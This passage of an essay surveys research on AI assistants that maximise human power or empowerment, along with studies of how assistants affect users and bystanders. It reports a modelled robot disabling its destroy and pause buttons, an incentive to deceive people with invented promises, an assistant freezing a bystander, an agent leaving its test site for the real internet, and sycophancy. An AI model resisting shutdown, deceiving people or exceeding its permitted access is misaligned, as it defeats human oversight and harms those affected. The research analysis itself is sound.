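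Human error alone doesn't produce the limit on how many options the robot should offer, although Heitzig and Potham present the limit as a way to avoid overwhelming people. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of 100 things. If the robot offers all of them, the person gets what they want 16.9% of the time. If it offers only 19, this falls to 10%, because the menu usually leaves out what they want. The shorter menu is better only if the designer accepts the preference for reliability that comes with setting ζ above 1. As ζ approaches 1, the size of the best menu grows without limit.

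The same kind of reasoning tells the robot when to check a command. Suppose a person wants the robot to do A or B, and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time it asks. The robot acts only after k matching answers in a row, counting the original command, and starts again if they differ. The person's chance of getting the right action, discounted by γ per answer, is

C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq).

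Here p is the probability that all k answers are right, and q is the probability that they disagree. With an error rate of ε = 10% and γ = 0.99, C is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once (k = 1), 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation (k = 2) and 0.958 if it asks for two (k = 3). The robot therefore does best by asking for one confirmation. With an error rate of 1%, it would obey at once.

This assumes that each answer is independent of the last. Many people confirm things without reading them, so they would also confirm a wrong command. If the second answer always repeats the first, checking lowers C to 0.882 because it only adds delay. Asking people to restate what they want would match the model more closely than giving them a "yes" button.

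The robot also gains by making commitments that help people plan. Suppose there are three unlabelled buttons, each of which makes the robot open a different door. Someone who presses at random reaches any given goal a third of the time, so their goal-based power is −1.58 bits. Labelling the buttons raises it to 1.58 bits, although the robot responds to each button as before. Heitzig and Potham proved that a robot which can bind itself does at least as well by promising in advance to do what it would have done anyway. The proof covers a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out.

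A complicated policy is too long to describe on a button's label. If the robot has only a few buttons, Heitzig and Potham suggest grouping the possible goals and giving each button the policy that works best for one group. A system built this way could take orders without a theory of what the person wants. It is harder to bind the robot to its promises, which are of little use if its developers can't ensure that it keeps them.

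### Pausing and destroying the robot

The robot in the next model has a pause button and a destroy button, and it can disable either. The person has y bits of power with the robot's help and x without it. Heitzig and Potham count each working button as one more bit of power, because it gives the person another option. They found that the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button.

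In the numerical example, y is 100, x is 90 and the robot discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step. The pause button adds one bit, but each step spent paused loses ten, so the button is worth having only if the person will use it on less than about one step in ten (near one in eleven by the full calculation). Destruction removes ten bits at every later step. Under the approximate formula, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if the chance that someone presses it is below about one in a thousand per step.

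The least reassuring result is that the robot disables the pause button when it expects people to use it often, which may be when they have the most reason to. More helpful robots are also harder to stop. If the robot's help were worth 50 bits instead of 10, it would disable the button once it expected people to pause it more than about 2% of the time. Carey and Everitt's requirement that an AI system be safe to shut down addresses the same danger of a system becoming too useful to switch off.

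The robot behaves this way because the model doesn't allow for it to be faulty. Its understanding of the world and its measure of power are both correct, so a person who destroys it only loses a good assistant. Real people would press the button because they suspected a fault. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance at every step that it will break down or become corrupted, with power counting negatively once it is corrupted. That should make it less likely to encourage dependence and might give it a reason to keep the destroy button, though they haven't shown that it would. They leave open whether refusing to be destroyed is undesirable, since the robot refuses only when it calculates that people will have more power as a result. But people would need to be able to overrule that calculation, so a designer should keep the off switch outside the objective.

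The robot may also end up with more power than the people it serves. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and tells a person everything it finds. If the robot alone can understand some of the findings, sharing them increases its own power more than the person's.

### Whether help without a goal is weak help

An assistant that doesn't know what someone wants has to spend some of its effort on things they don't want. In the grid, Du's empowerment robot took 4.8 steps to get people from the centre to their goal, while a robot that knew the goal took 1.9. The hovering copilot caused a worse problem than delay. But assistants that inferred the goal from a bad list failed about half the time, and Franzmeyer's helpers did better at tag than helpers trained on the leader's real reward. So not knowing the goal hurt performance in these tests, but less than being confidently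 wrong about it did.

The simulated people in the grid couldn't tell the robot anything. When a person can say what they want, an assistant that has committed to following instructions can be very helpful without inferring goals. The objection is strongest when the person can't say what they want. A patient with an infection may not know which of twenty drugs to ask for, so unlocking the pharmacy does little for them. Goal-based power handles this case better than empowerment does, because it depends on what the person would manage to achieve. Explaining what each drug does raises the score, while adding another drug may lower it.

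Another reply is to combine measures of ability with beliefs about the person's goals. Du and colleagues noticed that their goal-inferring robot could have escaped every deadlock by switching to empowerment, because the person was standing beside the blocked goal and a robot trying to give them more room would have moved the block. They called for hybrid methods. Heitzig and Potham suggested weighting each goal by the robot's current beliefs about what the person wants, which would make goal-based power a hybrid method.

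In the unreliable hall, the robot gives the person the best chance of reaching their goal if it carries them to A only when it is more than 80% sure that they want A. The mixture keeps this threshold with ζ = 1, but ζ = 2 lowers it to 64%. A robot that was 70% sure would then carry them and be right 70% of the time, although they would have succeeded 80% of the time alone. Because the preference for reliability makes the robot take over too early, a designer who mixes in beliefs should set ζ to 1.

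Setting ζ to 1 would normally remove the limit on the size of a menu, but the robot's beliefs about the person's goals provide a better limit. An extra option now helps only if the person is likely enough to want it to outweigh the added confusion. With β = 3 and 19 options already on the menu, a twentieth is worth adding if it is at least half as likely to be wanted as the average existing option. The menu is therefore shorter when the robot is more certain about what the person wants.

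A mixed system can still fail as Du's goal-inferring robot did if it gives the real goal a weight of zero, because it then has no reason to keep that goal within reach. Giving every goal at least a small weight would stop the system from blocking one for no benefit, as the robot did when it left a block on the goal. But the system could still give up an unlikely goal for a small improvement to a likely one. Neither Du's group nor Heitzig and Potham have tested a mixture, so it isn't known how much of goal inference's speed it would keep.

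## Weighing the abilities of several people

Most of the assistants described so far had only one person to consider. In a shared building, an assistant that makes more room for its user may take that room from someone else. A designer then has to decide how to weigh one person's ability against another's.

### Help that costs a bystander

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* studies an assistant that tries to help a user while a bystander shares the same space. For example, an assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for the manager's colleagues to meet, even though nobody designed it to obstruct them and it may have no information about their plans.

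The study uses effective empowerment, as Myers and colleagues did, but looks only a few steps ahead. It adds up the bystander's empowerment over a whole run, with later steps counting slightly less, and compares two assistants:

D = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant.

If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

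This definition detects some losses that reachability misses. Suppose a robot wheels the bystander into a different room each day, whichever door they choose. The bystander still gets to every room, but their choices have no effect, so their empowerment is zero.

A theorem gives a condition for disempowerment. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander ten more times than the reference assistant would, and each one reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander loses at least 2 bits from these actions, and ends up worse off if everything else the assistant does restores less than that. The theorem adds up losses and gains but does little to predict them, because a designer can't know how often an assistant will take such actions until it has been trained.

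The experiments used 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal square, earn a reward of 1 for reaching it and then get a new goal elsewhere. On every grid, one assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment and another learned to help the user reach their current goal, an objective called goal inference. The table shows how often each assistant disempowered the bystander.

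| What the assistant can do | Maximizing empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The gap between the objectives could be due to chance in the first two rows but not in the last two. Both objectives were tested on the same grids, so the layouts alone can't explain the gap. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user, so it may have less need to put boxes in the bystander's way.

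The definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it hurt them would score about 50%. Most of these figures are therefore weaker evidence of harm than they look, though the 96% is clear evidence. The grids were also unusual because the program that generated them always started the user where boxes could hem them in.

The researchers watched some of the worst cases in each condition. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed some towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and sat on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. In another grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant could have moved the box from anywhere but left it there, because the user's goals never appeared in that corner. An assistant that could freeze the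 bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Leaving the bystander trapped counts as disempowerment here only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random. Such an assistant would sometimes free the bystander. If the baseline were an assistant that does nothing, leaving the box alone would not count as disempowerment.

The study suggests why only one objective led the assistant to favor freezing the bystander. When the assistant is trying to get the user to a particular square, freezing the bystander stops their movements from interfering. The empowerment calculation already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant has less to gain by stopping them. If this is right, the 27% figure is low partly because the calculation uses this shortcut. An assistant with an accurate model of the bystander might be able to increase the user's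 empowerment by freezing the bystander at the right moment.

Real assistants also affect people they don't serve. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language-model assistants built around one user. Some assistants mistook another person's speech for the user's instructions, revealed stored information to people who shared the assistant, or made it possible to infer sensitive facts about people who had never used it. Standard chat formats have only one role for human input, so they don't distinguish between speakers. The review included only studies that identified a risk, so it can't show how common these problems are.

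### Adding the bystander to the objective

One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports a trial of this on 110 grids where people had to collect a key before a goal would count. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander on 106 of the grids. On those 106, maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less.

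When both people need the same gap between the boxes, some loss to the user is unavoidable. Whether the user should bear that loss is a moral question, and weighting everyone equally in the sum is only one answer. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a crowd.

A sum also doesn't reflect who has the ability. If the user gains 2 bits and the bystander loses their only bit, the total rises by 1 bit and the joint assistant counts this as an improvement.

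### Counting each person's shortage

Heitzig and Potham wanted a total that would reject that exchange. They first score each person's goal-based power, I, and then combine the scores of everyone affected:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with one term for each person.

The positive number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. When ξ is 1, a person's term, which we can call their shortage, is 1 divided by the number of goals they can reliably choose among. Someone with four such goals adds 1/4 to the total shortage, someone with two adds 1/2 and someone with one adds 1. P rises by one bit whenever the total shortage halves.

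The table compares the sum of bits with P for a user and a bystander who start with 1 bit each.

| Change | User, bystander | Sum of bits | P at ξ = 1 | P at ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| User gains 2, bystander loses 1 | 3, 0 | 3 | −0.17 | About 0 |
| User gains 1, bystander loses 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 1.44 |
| Each gains 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

At ξ = 1, the robot would still accept the third row, where the bystander loses half a bit, but it would refuse at ξ = 3.

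Several of the axioms behind the formula resemble those for one person's goals. The total must depend only on people's individual scores, regardless of who has which score, and must rise when any score rises. If someone has the same score in two situations, that person must not affect which situation ranks higher. The ranking must also stay the same if everything takes longer for everybody, since each person then loses the same number of bits. Together, these axioms allow three kinds of total, which add up people's bits, a quantity that grows exponentially with their bits, or a shortage that shrinks exponentially as their bits increase.

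Heitzig and Potham also require that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged. Only the shortage meets this requirement, because a sum of bits or of growing exponentials would become infinite. Either of two other requirements would also lead to the shortage. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their positions, must raise the total. The other is that no gain to one person can offset certain losses to another who started level with them. Anyone who prefers a simple sum has to reject all three requirements.

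The requirement about the all-powerful person also affects ordinary people, because the formula it supports gives little weight to those who have many options. At ξ = 1, cutting someone from 1,024 options to 32 adds only 0.03 to the total shortage. Raising another person from two options to the equivalent of 2.13 would offset this. That may be acceptable if the lost options were luxuries. If the person who lost them is a surgeon who needs them to treat patients, the patients' scores should also fall, but only if the robot's model connects the surgeon's options to the patients' health.

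A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't treat great power as a danger in itself. If someone's power rises from 10 bits to 20, P improves slightly. P gets worse only if the robot predicts that this person will reduce what others can achieve. Tenants whose landlord could evict them at any time, but probably won't, would therefore lose little in the score, although many of them would say they are not free.

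### How far the last choice is protected

Heitzig and Potham conclude from the formula that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, taking one person from 1 bit of power to 0 can't be offset by any increase in the power of k others who start with 1 bit each.

With ξ = 1, this protects a person from being sacrificed for the gain of one other person. Two people with two options each have a total shortage of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them is left with a single option, that person's shortage alone is 1. The other person's shortage stays above zero however many options they gain, so the total is higher than before.

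With ξ = 3, a person with two options has a shortage of 1/8, so eight such people have a total shortage of 1. If one of them loses their last choice, the total exceeds 1 whatever the robot does for the other seven.

The protection ends abruptly when one more person stands to gain. At ξ = 1, three people with two options each have a total shortage of 1.5. The robot can offset one person's drop to a single option by giving each of the other two more than four options. At ξ = 3, it can offset the same loss by giving eight others more than four options each.

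Heitzig and Potham compared this protection with the idea that every person has some minimal rights. At ξ = 1, which they chose in 2025, it is much weaker than a right, since the interests of two strangers can outweigh it. They calculated that, at the same setting and when people have many options, the robot can make up for one person losing one of k options by giving two more to someone else who has k, or five more to someone who has 2k.

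A designer could raise ξ to protect individuals from being outweighed by larger groups, but this has absurd results. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to a million others requires ξ to be about 20. At that setting, the robot would cut 100,000 people from 1,024 options to two if this raised one person from 0 to 0.01 bits. It would also take nearly everything other people had to help someone with an incurable illness only slightly.

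The designer would do better to use a mild value of ξ for everyday trade-offs and a separate rule against taking away anyone's last remaining choice. The rule needs an exception for emergencies in which somebody will lose their last choice whatever the robot does, or it would forbid every action. But the designer can debate that exception openly, whereas a similar judgment is hard to notice when it is built into an exponent by choosing a large ξ.

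Dividing resources is an easier case. If each unit of money adds one bit, splitting four units equally between two people leaves a total shortage of 1/2 at ξ = 1, compared with 1.06 if one person gets all four. Heitzig and Potham find that the robot prefers an equal split unless the benefits grow very steeply with the amount. It would give a whole wheelchair to one person, for example, because half a wheelchair is no use to anyone.

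### Taking turns and taking risks

A robot also has to compare power now with power later, and a safe plan with a risky one. Heitzig and Potham's long-term score is

L = −log₂ E[ (Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ ],

where Pₜ is the total across people t steps ahead and γ is the discount factor. Larger values of η (eta) make the robot avoid periods when people have little power, and larger values of ρ (rho) make it avoid uncertainty.

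Suppose ρ, η and ξ are all 1 and the robot is planning for one person and one moment. It can give the person 1 bit for certain, or toss a coin that gives them 3 bits or none. The gamble offers more bits on average, 1.5 instead of 1. But its average shortage is (1/8 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.56, which is higher than the 0.5 for the safe plan, so the robot chooses the safe plan.

The treatment of time is more doubtful. The robot first combines everyone's power at each moment and then combines the moments. Heitzig and Potham also describe the reverse order, in which the robot first scores each person's whole life and then combines those scores. The table compares the two orders for two people over two periods, without discounting. Lower totals are better.

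| Arrangement | Bits in period 1 | Bits in period 2 | Moments first, η = 2, ξ = 1 | Lives first, η = 1, ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| The same person is always behind | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| They rise together | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1.25 | 1.125 |

If the robot combines the two people's power at each moment before combining the moments, it can't distinguish taking turns at having more power from leaving the same person permanently behind, because both give the same result at each moment. It also ranks both above the arrangement where the two people are always equal and both improve. Heitzig and Potham found it natural to prefer taking turns to rising together, because humanity's total power is then steadier. People who care about fairness between individuals will probably prefer to combine each person's power over their lifetime first,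 which ranks the permanent inequality last.

Heitzig and Potham chose to combine moments first mainly for practical reasons. This order is common in climate economics, and it gives a measure of people's present power that the robot can use as a reward at each step or as a limit. For example, the robot could help its user in any way that did not reduce humanity's long-term total below the present level. Such a limit might suit an assistant working near bystanders, though at ξ = 1 it would still let gains to two people offset one person's loss. Their only experiment so far involved one person, so it did not test any of these ways of weighing people against each other.

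### Who is in the total

The axioms guarantee equal treatment only to people on the robot's list. Anyone missing from it is in the bystander's position, and the robot gives their losses no weight. Chen and colleagues describe people who enter an assistant's records because a friend mentioned them or a microphone picked up their voice. An assistant would have to notice such people and estimate what they can do before it could give them any weight.

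The total, P, also falls whenever a person is added and nobody else's power changes, because everyone has some shortage. At ξ = 1, one person with two options gives a total of 1 bit, and two such people give 0. This is troubling because a robot that could influence how many people are born would have a reason to discourage births.

If people leave the list when they die, the robot would also improve its score by letting them die, and would gain most from the deaths of those with the least power. The designer therefore has to keep dead people on the list with a low score and decide how long they stay. Dividing the total shortage by the number of people would remove the automatic penalty on births, but the robot would still gain if someone with a larger shortage than average died and left the list. Adding an all-powerful person would also now change the result.

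Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population ethics and deciding who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties in very large settings. These problems arise in small settings too. A hospital robot, for example, would have to decide how to count newborn babies, patients in comas and people who die during its shift.

### Goals that cannot all be met

People's goals can conflict even if no robot is involved. Suppose Ann wants to be in the same room as Bob and Bob wants to avoid her. Whatever they do, exactly one of them succeeds, so their rewards always add up to 1.

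In 2021, Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, studied games of this kind. He defined each player's power as the highest expected reward that player could get, given how the others behave, averaged over the goals the player might have. He proved that when the players' rewards always add up to the same number, their powers add up to at least that number. The two totals are equal only if everyone is responding as well as possible to everyone else, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

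If Ann and Bob both go to room A out of habit, Ann has a power of 1 because she is already with Bob. Bob also has a power of 1, because he could escape by choosing B. Their powers add up to 2, although only one of them can succeed. If both choose among the three rooms at random, Ann has a one in three chance of finding Bob and Bob has a two in three chance of avoiding her, so their powers add up to 1.

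A robot that maximized the sum of such powers would have a reason to keep both Ann and Bob in their habits, since Bob's unused chance to escape counts toward the sum along with Ann's success. Goal-based power avoids this particular error because it depends on what people would actually do, so if Bob always goes to A, his chance to escape doesn't count.

Goal-based power is inaccurate in a different way when many people want the same thing. To calculate what one person can achieve, Heitzig and Potham average over everyone else's possible goals as if they were equally likely and unrelated. Suppose two people use the reliable hall, each room holds one person, and a coin toss decides who gets in if both choose the same room. On this assumption, each person has a 5/6 chance of getting whichever room they want, and each scores 1.06 bits. If both in fact want C, each has a 1/2 chance of getting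 it. The robot would therefore underestimate competition for things like popular schools and well-paid jobs. Statistics about what people tend to want would correct this without revealing any individual's goal.

Even when people's goals conflict, one person's gain doesn't always equal another's loss. The economist Itai Sher illustrated this in a 2018 post on the LSE Business Review blog, using three voters and two candidates. In a majority vote, each voter decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens half of the time if those two choose independently and at random. If one voter drawn by lot picks the winner instead, each voter decides the result only a third of the time.

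Heitzig and Potham's formulas agree with Sher, as the following calculation shows.

| Who decides | Chance that each voter's candidate wins | Goal-based power at ζ = 2, bits | P at ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 75% | 0.17 | −1.42 |
| A voter drawn by lot | 67% | −0.17 | −1.75 |
| Always Ann | 100% for Ann, 50% for the others | 1 for Ann, −1 for the others | −2.17 |

A robot could help people a lot by improving how they make decisions together. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the formula could also include the power of groups to attain shared goals, which might capture what the members of a family or town can do together but not alone.

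The robot might also raise people's scores by deceiving them about each other. For example, two neighbours may share a well that will run dry if both use it freely. If each will hold back only if they think the other has promised to, the robot has a reason to invent the promises. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts.

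A score based on outcomes also doesn't measure whether people agreed to them. Sher imagines a man named Joe selling his home to a developer for $300,000, and compares this with someone forcing Joe out and paying him the same amount. Joe ends up with the same money and the same remaining options in both cases, but he could have refused only in the first. A long-term score includes Joe's ability to refuse the voluntary sale while he still has it, but afterwards the score is the same for both cases. This matters a great deal for a robot that moves options from one person to another, because it may compensate everyone fully without ever asking them.

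### Giving people the means to harm each other

Some abilities consist of power over other people. Suppose Ann has four options and Bob has two, and the robot can give Ann a key that lets her lock Bob in a room. If locking Bob in counts as one of Ann's possible goals, the key gives her a fifth option. At ξ = 1, her shortage falls from 1/4 to 1/5, a gain of 0.05. If she uses the key, Bob's shortage rises from 1/2 to 1. The robot therefore expects a net gain from giving Ann the key if it thinks the chance that she will use it is below 10%.

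Heitzig and Potham expect that aversion to inequality will make their robot especially reluctant to provide the means to harm others. This happens when the likely victim has more power to lose than the person asking would gain. But aversion to inequality can have the opposite effect, because a person with few options benefits more from a new one. If Ann started with only two options, the key would reduce her shortage by 1/6, and the robot would give it to her if it estimated the chance of her using it at below a third.

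The simplest correction is to make the goal set exclude goals like locking Bob in. Ann then gains nothing from the key, so any chance that she will use it is a reason for the robot to refuse. Many abilities can't be sorted so easily. A car, for example, can be used to take someone to work or to run somebody over. For these, the designer has to keep the useful goals and rely on the robot's estimate of the risk to others, perhaps with a fixed limit on how much risk one person's gain can justify.

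## Checking whether a system leaves people able to decide

We could calculate a person's ability in the hall because we knew every room, every goal and how well each door worked. Nobody has such a model for someone who talks to a chatbot every day, so an evaluator has to rely on records of what people did with a system, tests of how it responds, and experiments on its users. The formal definition compares how well a particular person could achieve a range of goals with the system with how well they could have done otherwise. Most of the available evidence covers only part of that comparison.

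### What conversations reveal

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, language models read and rated the conversations, then summarized groups of similar ones.

A person counts as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly concern the potential for each problem.

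| Problem | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

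About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with fewer than 1% of conversations about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

These rates are rough. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. Actual harm was visible only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, so the last column probably understates it.

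Sharma and colleagues say their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities, so it also differs from a loss of ability. A prisoner who can do very little can still count as empowered if they understand their situation and act on their own values. Someone who lets an AI write a public comment that misrepresents their views counts as disempowered, even though they could have written their own. Disempowerment in this sense overlaps with a loss of ability when false beliefs stop people from using their options. If the robot convinces someone that the door to C is locked, they won't try it, and a measure that models their real behaviour will record the loss.

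Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring picture in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They analysed 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026 and classified 72% as led by the human with the AI's help. The AI did most of the work in 18% of conversations overall, but in 59% of those about making presentations. People copied answers unchanged less often as the stakes rose. But they reworked answers 52% of the time on the highest-stakes tasks, compared with 60% on the tier below.

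Shao and colleagues refined their rating instructions on ten conversations per question until the results matched their own ratings, then reported 100% accuracy on those same conversations. Their sample also excluded Claude's products for autonomous work, where people presumably delegate more.

A person can lead a conversation with an AI without reaching an independent judgment. The AI led only 5% of conversations giving personal medical guidance, yet health was among the riskier subjects in the earlier study. A patient can ask all the questions and still come away with a false belief. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) similarly argues that when people delegate work to an AI, making the final choice about whether to use its output does not by itself give them control over the resulting action.

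### Whether approval rises as ability falls

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. Unlike people who regret something, people who have been misled usually don't know that anything went wrong.

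The raters chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how they would have rated more careful answers. The researchers therefore also tested a preference model, a program that predicts human ratings and supplies rewards during training. They wrote 360 prompts to invite disempowering answers and had the preference model choose among up to 32 answers to each. Giving it more answers to choose from did not clearly change the share of disempowering ones it picked, so training on its scores would do little to correct the problem.

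Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users, show that approval of a system can rise while users' judgment gets worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic answers worsened participants' judgment, but participants trusted the sycophantic model more. Sycophancy doesn't always leave people worse off, though. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that advice from a measurably sycophantic model still improved accuracy, on average, where there was a right answer. These experiments concern particular judgments and choices, so they don't establish that approval rises while people's ability to pursue many different goals falls.

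### Testing how assistants respond

An evaluator can set up situations that invite problems instead of waiting for them to appear in real conversations. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours they thought would support human agency and tested 25 language models on them. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 3,000 candidate requests, and an automatic process selected 500 varied ones. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored the answers.

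| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39% |
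| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the model to be a partner, friend or professional adviser | 33% |

Each answer started with ten points and lost some for each fault. On the learning test, for example, an answer lost seven points for giving the complete solution and four for asking no guiding questions. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, with 25%. Newer models did not always score higher. Several versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% for social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%.

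Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, o3's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the other people's ratings was 0.32. People evidently disagree about what supports agency.

The six behaviours also reflect different ideas of autonomy. An assistant gains points for following a person's strange values but loses points for making a decision when the person begs it to. Someone who thinks autonomy means having the final say could object that people are entitled to delegate their decisions. An average over all six behaviours hides this disagreement. A high score on deferring decisions to the person could also come from an assistant that is just unhelpful.

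These tests use a single request and reply, but *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) simulated a total of 48,540 conversations of up to six turns with ten recent models. On agency and purpose, the models showed the desirable behaviour in 56% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 44%. On learning, the figures were 46% and 16%.

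The simulated users were unusually persistent, and reviewers judged that 71% of a sample put significant or extreme pressure on the model, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often assistants avoid undermining learning in ordinary use. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, although a majority of the human experts agreed with its verdict in 83% of the cases they reviewed.

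Neither benchmark measures effects on people. In the hall, this would be like checking whether the robot gives good directions but not whether anyone reaches the right room.

### Measuring influence from transcripts

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a quantity much closer to the formal definitions, but for the AI rather than for people. Its method, EELMA, uses records of an AI agent's actions and what it observed afterwards to estimate effective empowerment, the measure Myers and colleagues used to train an assistant.

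Texts can describe the same state in different words, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". To handle this, EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions are close together. It then applies contrastive learning, as Myers and colleagues did, to estimate how much each action mattered.

In text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Song and colleagues then removed the automatic login from the administration site of a simulated shop. GPT-4o found the password and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Entering a valid password scored 0.15 bits on average, while entering an invalid one scored −0.11. True values can't be negative, so the estimates are imprecise, but the method identified the moment when the agent gained access to much more of the site.

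High scores can also be misleading. One model left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs on a simulated forum, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it do the task. In a customer service test, small models made varied invalid requests and got varied error messages, which the method also counted as influence.

EELMA could therefore help detect an AI system that is gaining power, but it doesn't measure how that affects the people around the system. If the robot gets a master key, its score should rise whether it uses the key to let people into C or to lock them out. An evaluator could adapt the method by treating a person's instructions as the actions and measuring how strongly they affect the result. But, as in the rewired hall, strong influence doesn't mean that people get what they want, so the evaluator would have to check that separately.

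### Testing people with and without the system

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomized trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others did so without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

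| Trial | Solved after losing the AI | Solved without ever having it | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped without ever having it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

While they had the AI, participants in the fraction trials solved more problems than the control group. The first trial probably exaggerates the harm after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the AI could solve those problems for weak participants, so more of them stayed in the AI group. The second trial selected people with a test before the AI was available, and the gap between the groups was 6 percentage points, compared with 17 in the first trial. The difference in skipping in the second trial could be due to chance.

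In the second trial, people who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final test followed immediately, so the trials don't show whether the effect lasts or grows with daily use.

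Someone who will always have the AI has not necessarily lost ability if they do worse without it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of losing the skill of navigating by the stars while gaining GPS. Suppose people in the hall reach the room they want 95% of the time with the robot, but only 60% of the time after losing it. People who never had a robot succeed 80% of the time. On average, the robot's users do better than people who never had one unless it is unavailable more than about 43% of the time. But the robot's owner can take it away, which gives the owner power over them even if it never breaks down.

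### A checking procedure

An evaluator can combine these methods in the following order.

1. Name the people whose ability is at stake. This includes people the system affects without serving, such as someone who receives messages that an AI wrote for their partner. A sign of failure is that users gain because someone outside the study loses.

2. Write down the goal set before seeing any results. Nobody can list every goal, but the evaluator can ask a wide range of people what they want to do, then add unusual goals and ones the product was not designed for. The system fails if it serves popular goals but obstructs or refuses harmless unusual ones. Usage records may hide this failure, because people stop asking for things a system won't do.

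3. State the comparison case. It could be no AI, a search engine, a human adviser or last year's version. As with baselines in training, the choice can determine the result, and a check is worthless if the comparison is so bad that any system would pass.

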